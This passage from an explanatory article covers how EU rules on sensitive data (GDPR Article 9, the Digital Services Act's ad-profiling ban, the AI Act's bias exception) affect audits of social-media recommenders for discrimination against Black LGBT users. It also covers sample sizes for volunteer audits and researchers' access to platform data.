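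The Digital Services Act is stricter about advertisements. Under Article 26, platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses these sensitive categories, even with consent. In 2024, after questions from the Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their LinkedIn group membership, which could have revealed such traits. The ban doesn't cover ordinary recommendations. With a viewer's explicit consent, a platform may therefore recommend a lesbian creator's video to her because it has inferred that she is a lesbian, but it may not use that inference to choose the ad that follows.

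### Do these rules hinder audits?

Article 9 of the GDPR makes some audits harder because it restricts the information a company would need to compare Black LGBT users with others. But the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess whether their systems threaten fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination.

Asking volunteers to state their identities can solve much of this problem. A company would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 50% to 30%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If one volunteer in 100 were Black and LGBT, about 9,300 volunteers would be enough, a small number for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The company could keep their answers apart from the recommender and delete them after the test, whereas a feed that targets intersections needs a continuing record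 of everyone. The volunteers might be more open about their identities than other people, though, which could bias the result.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, expressly permitted processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The permission applied only to systems classed as high-risk, which did not include social media feeds. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems.

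Outside researchers who use controlled accounts don't need sensitive data about viewers, because the viewers are invented. They do have to label creators by race and sexuality, which is easier to justify when the creators have stated these publicly. Researchers who collect viewing histories from real users can ask for explicit consent, or in some countries rely on a legal exception for research.

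Access to platforms' data may be the bigger obstacle. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data under the Digital Services Act. The same month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for similar failings. Even with full access, researchers would not learn users' race or sexuality if the platform had never asked about them.
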